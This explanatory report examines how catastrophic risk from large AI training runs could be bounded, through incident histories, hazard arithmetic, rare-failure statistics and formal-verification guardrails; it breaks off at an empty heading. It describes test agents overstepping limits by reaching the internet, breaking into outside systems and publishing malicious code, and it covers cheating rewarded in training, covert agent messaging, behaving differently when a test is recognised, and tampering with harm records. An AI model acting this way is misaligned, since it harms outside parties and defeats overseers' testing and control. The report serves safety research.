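# Limiting the risk of catastrophe from very large AI training runs: what can be guaranteed, and who would supply the guarantee

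## What can go wrong in a very large training run, and what a limit on the risk would say

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day, able to write, program and operate a computer. Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build each model in a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months and can use hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Many researchers think a very large run carries some chance of catastrophe, because the model could escape its developer's control or help someone carry out an attack. Nobody has measured that chance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic study of competing AI companies, lists estimates ranging from 5–10 percent (the medians in surveys of AI researchers) to 75 percent.

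Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are rare but so harmful that they dominate the expected loss. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) treats AI catastrophe this way, using a toy model in which a small shift in one quantity near a threshold produces an enormous loss. If this is even roughly right, months of harmless operation are poor evidence of safety, because few of the events that matter occur in ordinary months. A limit on the risk therefore has to address these rare outcomes directly. It would be a guarantee, meaning a claim, backed by evidence, that the probability of a stated harm is at most a stated number.

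### Where harm can enter

The first large stage of a run is pretraining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs) whenever the model makes mistakes. A model that only predicts data has few ways to act on the world, so the danger at this stage comes mostly from the weights themselves. They may now contain whatever the data contained about pathogens or software flaws, unless the developer filtered it out beforehand. They are also a file that a thief can copy and run without the developer's monitoring and filters. That risk starts with pretraining and lasts as long as a copy exists.

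The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model tasks, rewards outputs that succeed and penalises those that fail. Many of these tasks now require the model to work as an agent, running programs and using tools over many steps, usually inside a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). The rewards may strengthen habits that nobody intended, such as cheating on the task. An agent can also use its tools to do damage during training if the sandbox fails to contain it.

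Then the developer's own staff begin to use the model, often for research on its successor and often with fewer safeguards than apply to paying customers. Some models are only ever used internally. When a model is released to the public, some people deliberately misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. A developer can cut off such users if it serves the model from its own computers, but not if it publishes the weights for download.

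### The break-ins of 2026

Until 2026, the claim that a model could harm outsiders before its release rested mostly on argument. That July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company had not meant to release. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well the models could attack software.

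The trouble had begun two months earlier, in reinforcement learning. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and over the following weeks the store became an unauthorised message board. On May 26 an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that the company missed. When the cybersecurity tests resumed, agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for answers on outside services. By July 11 they were running code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until July 19.

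The company's investigation found that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. It also found that elaborate cheating had become more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model, and that the training had rewarded it. The model probably learned to cheat in training, though the damage occurred during testing.

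Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In one case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

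Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on faulty test equipment. In September it added a fourth case, from January, and largely withdrew that explanation. The models had encountered plenty of evidence that their targets were real, but their reasoning had explained it away. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time in a simulated version of its case, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

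Other testers had similar problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions there. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during an outside tester's evaluations, again because of a configuration error.

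These incidents are limited evidence of what could go wrong. The tests asked the models to attack something and ran without a released product's protections, which by Anthropic's analysis would have blocked its three main incidents. The Claude models stuck to the exercise they had been set and did not hide what they did. Nobody was hurt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that the economic damage at Hugging Face was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's forecast. The incidents themselves support the narrower claim that a guarantee covering only released models would have covered none of them.

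### What counts as a catastrophe

Others have since borrowed the definition of catastrophic risk written by California's legislators. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a human criminal directs with a model's help appears to fall outside the definition. The definition does cover risks before release, since it applies to developing, storing and using a model as well as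 to deploying it.

New York now uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with such laws, has nearly the same numbers but counts only fatalities. So does a draft federal bill from Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The figure of 50 is somewhat arbitrary, since an earlier draft of the Californian act, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, set it at 100.

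These thresholds are far below the outcomes that worry many researchers most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, covers harms starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses "catastrophe" to mean that humans irreversibly lose control over AI. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, some 160 million times the Californian threshold.

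An event that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, so a limit on the probability of killing more than 50 also limits the probability of extinction, provided that extinction would come as a single incident of a kind the Californian definition covers. A gradual loss of control, spread over many small events, might not meet that condition. Even when the limit does apply to extinction, it is likely to be much too loose. A society might accept a 1 percent chance of an industrial accident that kills 50 people, but very few would accept a 1 percent chance of extinction. The Californian definition describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material", which leaves open how small the probability should be.

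### The parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee has six parts: the harm, the period, the conditions, the probability, the confidence and the evidence. For example, a developer might guarantee that, for one year after training ends, the probability that the model contributes to an incident with more than 50 deaths is at most 1 in 10,000, as long as the model runs only on the developer's own servers under a given system of monitoring. The developer would have 95 percent confidence in this limit, based on a named set of tests and analyses.

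A risk figure means very little if the developer leaves out the period or the conditions it covers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, for example, cites two estimates of AI catastrophe. One is 75 percent, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and applies to a short period of very rapid AI progress at full speed. The other is 25 percent, from a team of forecasters, for a takeover by misaligned AI at any time before 2100. Both could be right, because they cover different periods and conditions.

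Conditions can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were acceptable on the condition that the models had no internet access, but for months they did have access. OpenAI's governance framework partly addresses this problem by having the company record, when it accepts a risk, the foreseeable circumstances in which its justification would no longer hold.

People often confuse confidence with probability. The probability is how often the harm would occur if the analysis is right, and the confidence is how likely the analysis is to be right. In the invented example, suppose the true chance of disaster is 1 in 100 in the remaining 5 percent of cases, where the tests missed something. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000, which is six times the number in the guarantee. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis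 is wrong. This is usually true when the stated probability is very small, and better evidence is then more useful than an even smaller stated probability.

### Danger over time

The longer a danger lasts, the likelier the catastrophe, and the standard tool for keeping track of this is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cut a period into many short slices. The chance of getting through one slice safely is 1 minus the hazard in that slice, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms. As the slices shrink, the product approaches exp(−H), where H is the accumulated hazard, the sum of the hazard rate over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

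P = 1 − exp(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so P is about 11 percent. P is a little under 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened earlier. The AI Futures Project has suggested a limit at about this level, with outside assessors holding each frontier company to an existential risk of 1 percent a month. One company at that ceiling for five years would accumulate H = 0.6, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Three companies at the ceiling for one year, each adding its own hazard, would accumulate 0.36, or 30 percent. The ceiling is still strict compared with the group's estimate for full speed, a 75 percent chance over 18 months. That corresponds to H of about 1.39, or an average of nearly 8 percent a month.

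Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes two sources of hazard. State hazard comes from the models that already exist, and it builds up with every month they stay in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. In an example with invented numbers, existing models add 0.5 percent a month and each new generation adds 2 percent once. Two generations in one year give H = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, a probability of 9.5 percent. If the same two generations take two years, H rises to 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, a probability of about 15 percent.

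On this arithmetic, slowing down makes things worse unless something else improves in the meantime. Even a complete pause would not bring the hazard to zero. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), AI systems that are already ahead of what safety research can handle keep generating risk while every company pauses. The case for delay depends on what safety research achieves with the extra time. In Gan's scenario, the hazard of the final model without protection is about 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it nearly six times to reach the ceiling. Gan says nobody has measured how long one halving takes.

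Each way of limiting these dangers, from mathematical proof to insurance, raises the same three questions. The first is how strong the limit is, meaning which harm it covers, at which stages, and with what probability and confidence. The second is whether someone who does not trust the developer can check it. In 2026 outsiders learned of Anthropic's break-ins only because the company searched its own files and published what it found. The third is who has reason to provide it. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model fear disaster only because it would end their own profits, and they ignore the harm to everyone else.

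## What testing can show about rare failures

The most direct way to measure a danger is to run the model many times and count the failures. The count is nearly always zero for the failures that matter most, and many failure rates could produce a count of zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the p for which such a record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

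(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A model within that bound could still fail 1,000 times in a billion uses, and people send language models billions of queries a day.

A small example comes from Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs of the model typically produced no failures, before or after the training. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be anything up to 1 in 670, so these runs were too few to show whether the training had helped. A few hundred thousand runs were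 needed to show that it had reduced the failure rate.

Limits on catastrophe require far more testing. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day, and the guarantee is that the chance of a mass-casualty incident over a year is at most 1 in 10,000. The chance that any one query causes such an incident must then be at most about 3 in 10^16. Showing this by direct testing would take about 10^16 trials without an incident, or 30,000 years of the model's full traffic.

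A clean record also gives less assurance about future trials than it seems to. If a tester initially considers every value of p equally likely, then after n clean trials the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half for large n.

### What aircraft engineers found

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this requirement still leaves about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

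In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system that fails with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight, or once in 10 billion hours on average. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Littlewood and Strigini followed the debugging of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the program had been tested for 22 times the average time between failures it had reached by then, and by the 130th, for 70 times. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000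 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can give confidence that it has not. A developer that trains a dangerous behaviour out of a model is in much the same position, because the training may change how the model behaves elsewhere.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate such extreme reliability in complex software, even when engineers combined several kinds of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

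AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers in that models are easy to copy. A million copies running at once would complete Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours of testing in about 14 months. But someone or something has to judge each result, and Butler and Finelli warn that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each run.

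### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a question it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 percent. Testers can estimate the probability that a given question will draw a harmful answer, even if an ordinary test finds none.

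Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They take perhaps 1,000 questions from the same source as the expected use and measure the probability p of the dangerous output for each. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and rank the scores. The highest score stands for the worst question in 1,000, and the tenth highest for the worst in 100. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record-breaking events, allows only three shapes for the far end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues argue for the one in which the ranked scores lie close to a straight line,

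log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one question in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

On such a line, the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. In a hypothetical example, the worst question in 100 has p = 10^-8 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10^-4. The exponent has halved, so p should be 10^-2 for the worst question in 10,000 and 10^-1 for the worst in 100,000. Testers could therefore use a test in which nothing went wrong to predict that some question will cause a failure one time in ten.

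Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes, however, the average error in predicting the worst question was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The researchers also checked the method over at most a thousandfold increase in questions, whereas going from a thousand test questions to a day's real traffic is a millionfold increase or more.

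### Distorting the model, and splitting the event

Importance sampling estimates p for a single question when p is very small. The tester samples from an altered copy of the model that often gives harmful answers. If the original model assigns an answer probability P and the copy assigns it probability Q, a harmful answer from the copy counts as P/Q instead of 1. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples is an unbiased estimate of p.

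For example, suppose the original answers harmfully 1 time in 10,000 and the copy 1 time in 10, and that every harmful answer has the same weight, 1/1,000. A thousand samples from the copy contain about 100 harmful answers, whose weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 1 in 10,000, which is the original's rate. A thousand samples from the original would probably contain no harmful answers.

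The recent methods differ mainly in how they make the rare event more common. Angell and colleagues push the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the weights to make the event common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues start with a safety-trained model and reverse the change that training made to its token probabilities, continuing past the untrained model until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there, estimate from the sampled failures how fast the logarithm of the rate is changing, and use that slope to estimate the real model's failure rate. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They repeatedly cut a generated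 text at a random point, have the model rewrite the rest, and favour versions closer to the rare property they are studying.

Splitting turns one rare event into a chain of likelier ones. If a sample has to pass through stages F1 and F2 on the way to failure F, then

P(F) = P(F1) × P(F2 given F1) × P(F given F2),

and five stages with a probability of 1/10 each make an event of 1 in 100,000. The tester generates a batch of samples, scores each for its closeness to failure, and keeps the closest tenth. These survivors are the starting points for a new batch that must be at least as close, and the process repeats until failures are common. As Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, calculate, about 100,000 samples can then do the work of 10 million.

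Closeness is hard to score because a model's refusal does not show how near it came to complying. Wang and colleagues derive a score from the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They use it to estimate the rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) for a given share of hostile users. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also use activations to split events, but in very small models.

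| Study | Model | Behaviour | Rarest case checked | Error | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers to harmful questions | About 1 in 10,000 | Close to direct counts for most questions | 10 to 20 times fewer |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Insecure code | A few in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of 3 | About 1,000 labelled, against hundreds of thousands |
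| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | A chosen token appears in a short text | About 1 in a billion | Typically within a factor of 15 in 95% of repeats, from 128 samples (GPT-2, events rarer than 1 in 10 million) | About 1,100, against 92 million (GPT-2, events between 10^-8 and 10^-7) |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Jailbreaks in a mixed population of users | 1 hostile user in 1,000 | 2.6% on average | 100,000, against 10 million (calculated for an event of 10^-5) |
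| Parulekar and Liu | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | A random input makes a chosen token the top choice | About 1 in a billion | Less bias than the best rival in two of three models | Direct sampling infeasible |
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Children's stories that are very hard to read | Rarer than 4.2 million direct samples could show | Probably the right order of magnitude | Same number of tokens as direct sampling, but reaches rarer events |

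Researchers have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion only for the appearance of a chosen token. They chose such simple events because they can check the estimates by another method. For harmful answers, they have checked estimates only down to about 1 in 10,000. The efficiency gains also shrink as events become more complicated. For single tokens in 50-token texts, Yang and colleagues' method needs about 80,000 times fewer samples, or about 950 times less computing once training the copy is included. For three tokens appearing together in a ten-token text, the largest reduction in computing was 35-fold. None of these events resembles an agent carrying out a long attack.

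Wang and colleagues' error of 2.6 percent also makes their results look more accurate than they are, because the reference values they used for comparison were themselves uncertain by about 28 percent either way.

For a safety limit, the worst kind of error is an estimate that is too low, and importance sampling can produce one without warning because it can only reweight failures that the distorted copy produces. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' programming tasks, the copy produced none of the real model's failures, and reweighting gave a failure rate nearly 80 times too low. Following the slope worked much better there, though in another task it gave only an eighth of the true rate. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far their estimate can rise above the true value, but a safety case needs a limit on how far it can fall below. Parulekar and Liu found that a rival method tends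 to overestimate rare events, and suggest that cautious auditors might prefer it for that reason.

Some of these methods are easier for outsiders to use than others. Dorman and colleagues' method requires only the model's outputs, so anyone with ordinary paid access could apply it. Angell and colleagues' method requires the weights. Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the full token probabilities of two versions of the model, which a developer would have to provide. An outsider who must rely on the developer's estimate cannot easily tell whether the distorted copy missed a kind of failure.

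### When the assumptions fail

All these numbers depend on assumptions about the trials, including that they are independent. Three million test questions generated from 3,000 templates may contain little more information than 3,000 questions, and the bound would then be closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in a million. Failures in real use can also be linked, so many small ones could happen together and add up to a large one. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Agents can also influence each other, as OpenAI's did through their message board.

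Tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, and language models are especially sensitive to such changes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their harmful questions without trying to defeat any safeguards. One question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, drew a harmful answer from a model called Phi-4 about once in a million attempts, while a rewording with the same meaning drew one about once in five. When they measured a random 30 percent of the reworded questions, they could predict the worst risks among the rest quite well, but only because both groups came from the same source. That condition fails when past test questions are used to predict risks from new users, new tools and new kinds of task.

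A judge, usually another language model, also has to recognise failures when they happen. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it misses every failure of some kind, the test puts no limit on that kind. Angell and colleagues note that a capable enough misaligned model could cause harm that the judge does not detect. False alarms are also a problem. If real failures happen once in a million trials and the judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided judges by measuring the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas, but they therefore missed dangerous answers worded differently.

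The rule of three applies to typical users, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Even if a model fails on an average of one in a million questions, one particular question may cause a failure half the time, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. An attacker can also succeed by persisting with a request that rarely works. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, someone who makes it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Wang and colleagues account for hostile users by making their share of the population an explicit number, but they have to assume both that share and how those users attack. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Developers hire people to look for weak spots, but as Yang and colleagues point out, finding an input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure would happen.

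### Models that recognise a test

Aircraft software has no idea whether it is flying a real plane. A language model may pick up on clues that it is in a test, such as an implausible story or a company that does not exist, and behave differently as a result. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − r) trials then say anything about how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real, and the bound on its failure rate in such situations becomes

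p ≤ 3/(n(1 − r)).

With three million clean trials and r = 0.99, the bound is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials can put a bound on p.

In practice r varies from test to test and is probably highest where evidence is most needed. Testers can take ordinary coding questions from real users, but they usually have to invent scenarios in which a model could seize a data centre or release a pathogen. More efficient estimation methods have the same problem. Importance sampling measures the probability of failure given a particular prompt, including any signs in the prompt that it is a test. Extrapolating from 1,000 recognisable tests predicts the results of a million recognisable tests, not behaviour in real use.

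Measuring r is difficult. A tester can ask the model whether it thinks it is in a test, or search its written reasoning for remarks saying so, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, as they did with real targets in the Claude break-ins of 2026. Believing that nothing is at stake can make a model either more reckless or better behaved, so testers cannot assume that test recognition always makes a model look safer than it is.

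Real use provides the cleanest evidence because the model has no test to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past usage or a small trial release, and applying their forecasts continuously after a model's launch to see whether a dangerous behaviour is getting closer. Such monitoring could work for harms that build up gradually, but it cannot justify the release or anything the model does inside the company beforehand.

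### A catastrophe that happens once

A failure rate is useful when the failures are small. If a model gives bad medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, the developer can count the cases, compensate people, correct the model, and count again to check whether the correction worked. An irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so nobody could observe its rate, compensate the victims or correct the model afterward.

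The relevant number of trials is also tiny. If the danger lies in a new training run, each run is one trial, however many times people later query the model. Sixty comparable runs without a disaster would put the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of disaster at about 5 percent per run. That bound assumes the next run resembles the earlier ones, but a frontier run is meant to produce a more capable model than any before it.

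Testing can still help if a catastrophe requires an earlier step that is reversible and common enough to measure. For example, if every route to catastrophe requires an agent to escape its sandbox, the probability of catastrophe is at most the probability of an escape, which testers can measure without harming anyone. The bound may be loose, since most escapes would end harmlessly. It also holds only if there is no other route, such as theft of the weights or a person who carries out the model's instructions. Ruling out other routes requires a mathematical proof about the system or a wider argument in which the test results are only one part, because no number of clean trials can rule them out.

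## Mathematical proofs of safety

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. If an engineer proves that a program never writes outside its own memory, no input can make it do so. In this kind of work, called formal verification, the engineer describes in a formal language how the program behaves and what it must never do, then proves that it never does it, in steps small enough for a computer to check. Some researchers hope to limit the danger from AI systems in the same way. This is difficult because a proof about an AI system's effects needs a description of everything the system can affect.

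### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them, so the AI can remain a black box.

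In an invented example, an AI system runs the pump that fills a water tank 500 cm deep. Every minute the AI sends an on or off command to a simple controller, which passes it to the pump. In the world model, the level rises by at most 2 cm a minute when the pump is on and does not rise when the pump is off. The specification is that the level never exceeds 500 cm. To meet it, the controller ignores the AI's command and turns the pump off whenever a minute begins with the level at 497 cm or higher.

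The proof shows that if the level is at most 500 cm at the start of a minute, it is still at most 500 cm at the end. If the level starts below 497 cm, it will be below 499 cm a minute later. If it starts at 497 cm or higher, the pump is off and the level does not rise. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so within the model, a tank that starts below the limit has zero probability of overflowing, whatever the AI asks for.

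In reality a valve can stick or a sensor can give a false reading. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 1 in 10 million per minute, the chance of an overflow is at most about 1 in 7,000 over a day and about 5 percent over a year. The proof does not supply ε. By the rule of three, engineers would have to watch such pumps for 57 years without a surprise to establish it by observation. The proof still makes their task easier, because they now have to study pumps and sensors instead of an AI system, which might recognise a test and behave better during it.

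The paper ranks versions of each of the three parts by how much safety they would provide. World models run from level 0 (none) to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. The tank's model, which human experts can audit in full, is level 3. It would reach level 4 if someone proved that it was a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. A hand-written rule about one limited property, such as the water level, is level 3. A level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in any situation.

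Verifiers are rated from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate, after a finite time, how much it has left unchecked. Level 9 provides a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 provides a proof that a person can read and follow. The tank's proof is at level 10, but the two parts that connect it to reality get middling marks.

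### A limit on harm when the right model is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. The system it describes keeps many theories and weighs each by how well it has predicted the data so far. When an AI agent proposes an action, a guardrail calculates the probability of harm under each plausible theory and blocks the action if the probability under any one of them exceeds a set limit. If one of the plausible theories is correct, the highest of these probabilities is at least as high as the one calculated under the correct theory.

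To decide which theories are plausible, the system gives each one a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as data come in. It then ranks the theories by their updated probabilities. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

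P(harm | true theory, data, action) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory i, data, action) among plausible theories i.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the real danger of any action at any time is no greater than the danger according to the most pessimistic plausible theory. This bound holds because evidence generated by the true theory is unlikely to count heavily against that theory. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as its probability stays above that level, it also stays above α, so the true theory remains in the plausible set.

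The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that a computer can calculate all these probabilities. It does not require the data to be independent. If the data are independent draws from a fixed source, then after enough data the guardrail needs to use only the theory for which probability times predicted harm is largest. This simpler version of the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

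The drawback of the guarantee is caution. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designers want 99 percent confidence, α must be below 1 in 100,000, and a theory with about that probability can be enough to block an action. A theory detailed enough to describe the real world would probably have a far smaller prior, which the designers would not know.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small gambling game. An agent chose among ten options whose payoffs depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and any payoff above a threshold caused an "explosion" that killed the agent and ended the game. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. When α was close to one, the agent often died, and the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. At intermediate values, the guardrail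 performed much like a simpler one that averaged the theories' predictions. The 1,024 possible strings had equal priors, so a 95 percent guarantee would require α below about 1 in 20,000, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

Another guardrail in the experiment was allowed to cheat by using the true theory. Its agent still died often when the limit on the chance of death was 10 percent per action, because 25 actions at that limit would carry a 93 percent chance of death overall.

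Another problem is that the system learns about harm from records, which an agent might tamper with. The theories "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of data can favour the first. If α is small enough, both theories probably stay in the plausible set, and the guardrail could block the first act of tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm. The paper leaves several other problems open, including how to calculate the probabilities at a realistic scale. A neural network would probably have to estimate them, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

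### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into *Safeguarded AI*, a programme to turn these ideas into technology. The programme, first led by David Dalrymple, aimed to develop quantitative safety guarantees, which ARIA thought other funders had neglected. In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, Nora Ammann recalls that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical fields.

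The programme's Technical Area 1 was to build a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Technical Area 2 was to supply the machine learning. In June 2025, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed an £18 million call for a single organisation to lead its second phase. By the end of that year, ARIA had moved away from its original plan for Technical Area 2 and expanded Technical Area 1.

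The programme also turned towards cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) explained that it needed results sooner because it now expected AI to change society sooner, and that information technology gives faster feedback than other fields. A US military research programme had already shown, a decade earlier, that formal verification could make software meaningfully more secure. Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple. In 2026 the agency committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

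So far the programme has produced mostly theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on probabilistic logic, the semantics of modelling languages and similar topics, and the agency has yet to make its early tools easy for outsiders to use. The programme has not produced a frontier model with a quantitative guarantee, and the change to Technical Area 2 has put that goal further off. It began as an attempt to prove that AI is safe and is now largely an attempt to use AI to prove that software is secure. The new goal is narrower, but progress towards it has been very fast.

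### What the software proofs of 2026 cover

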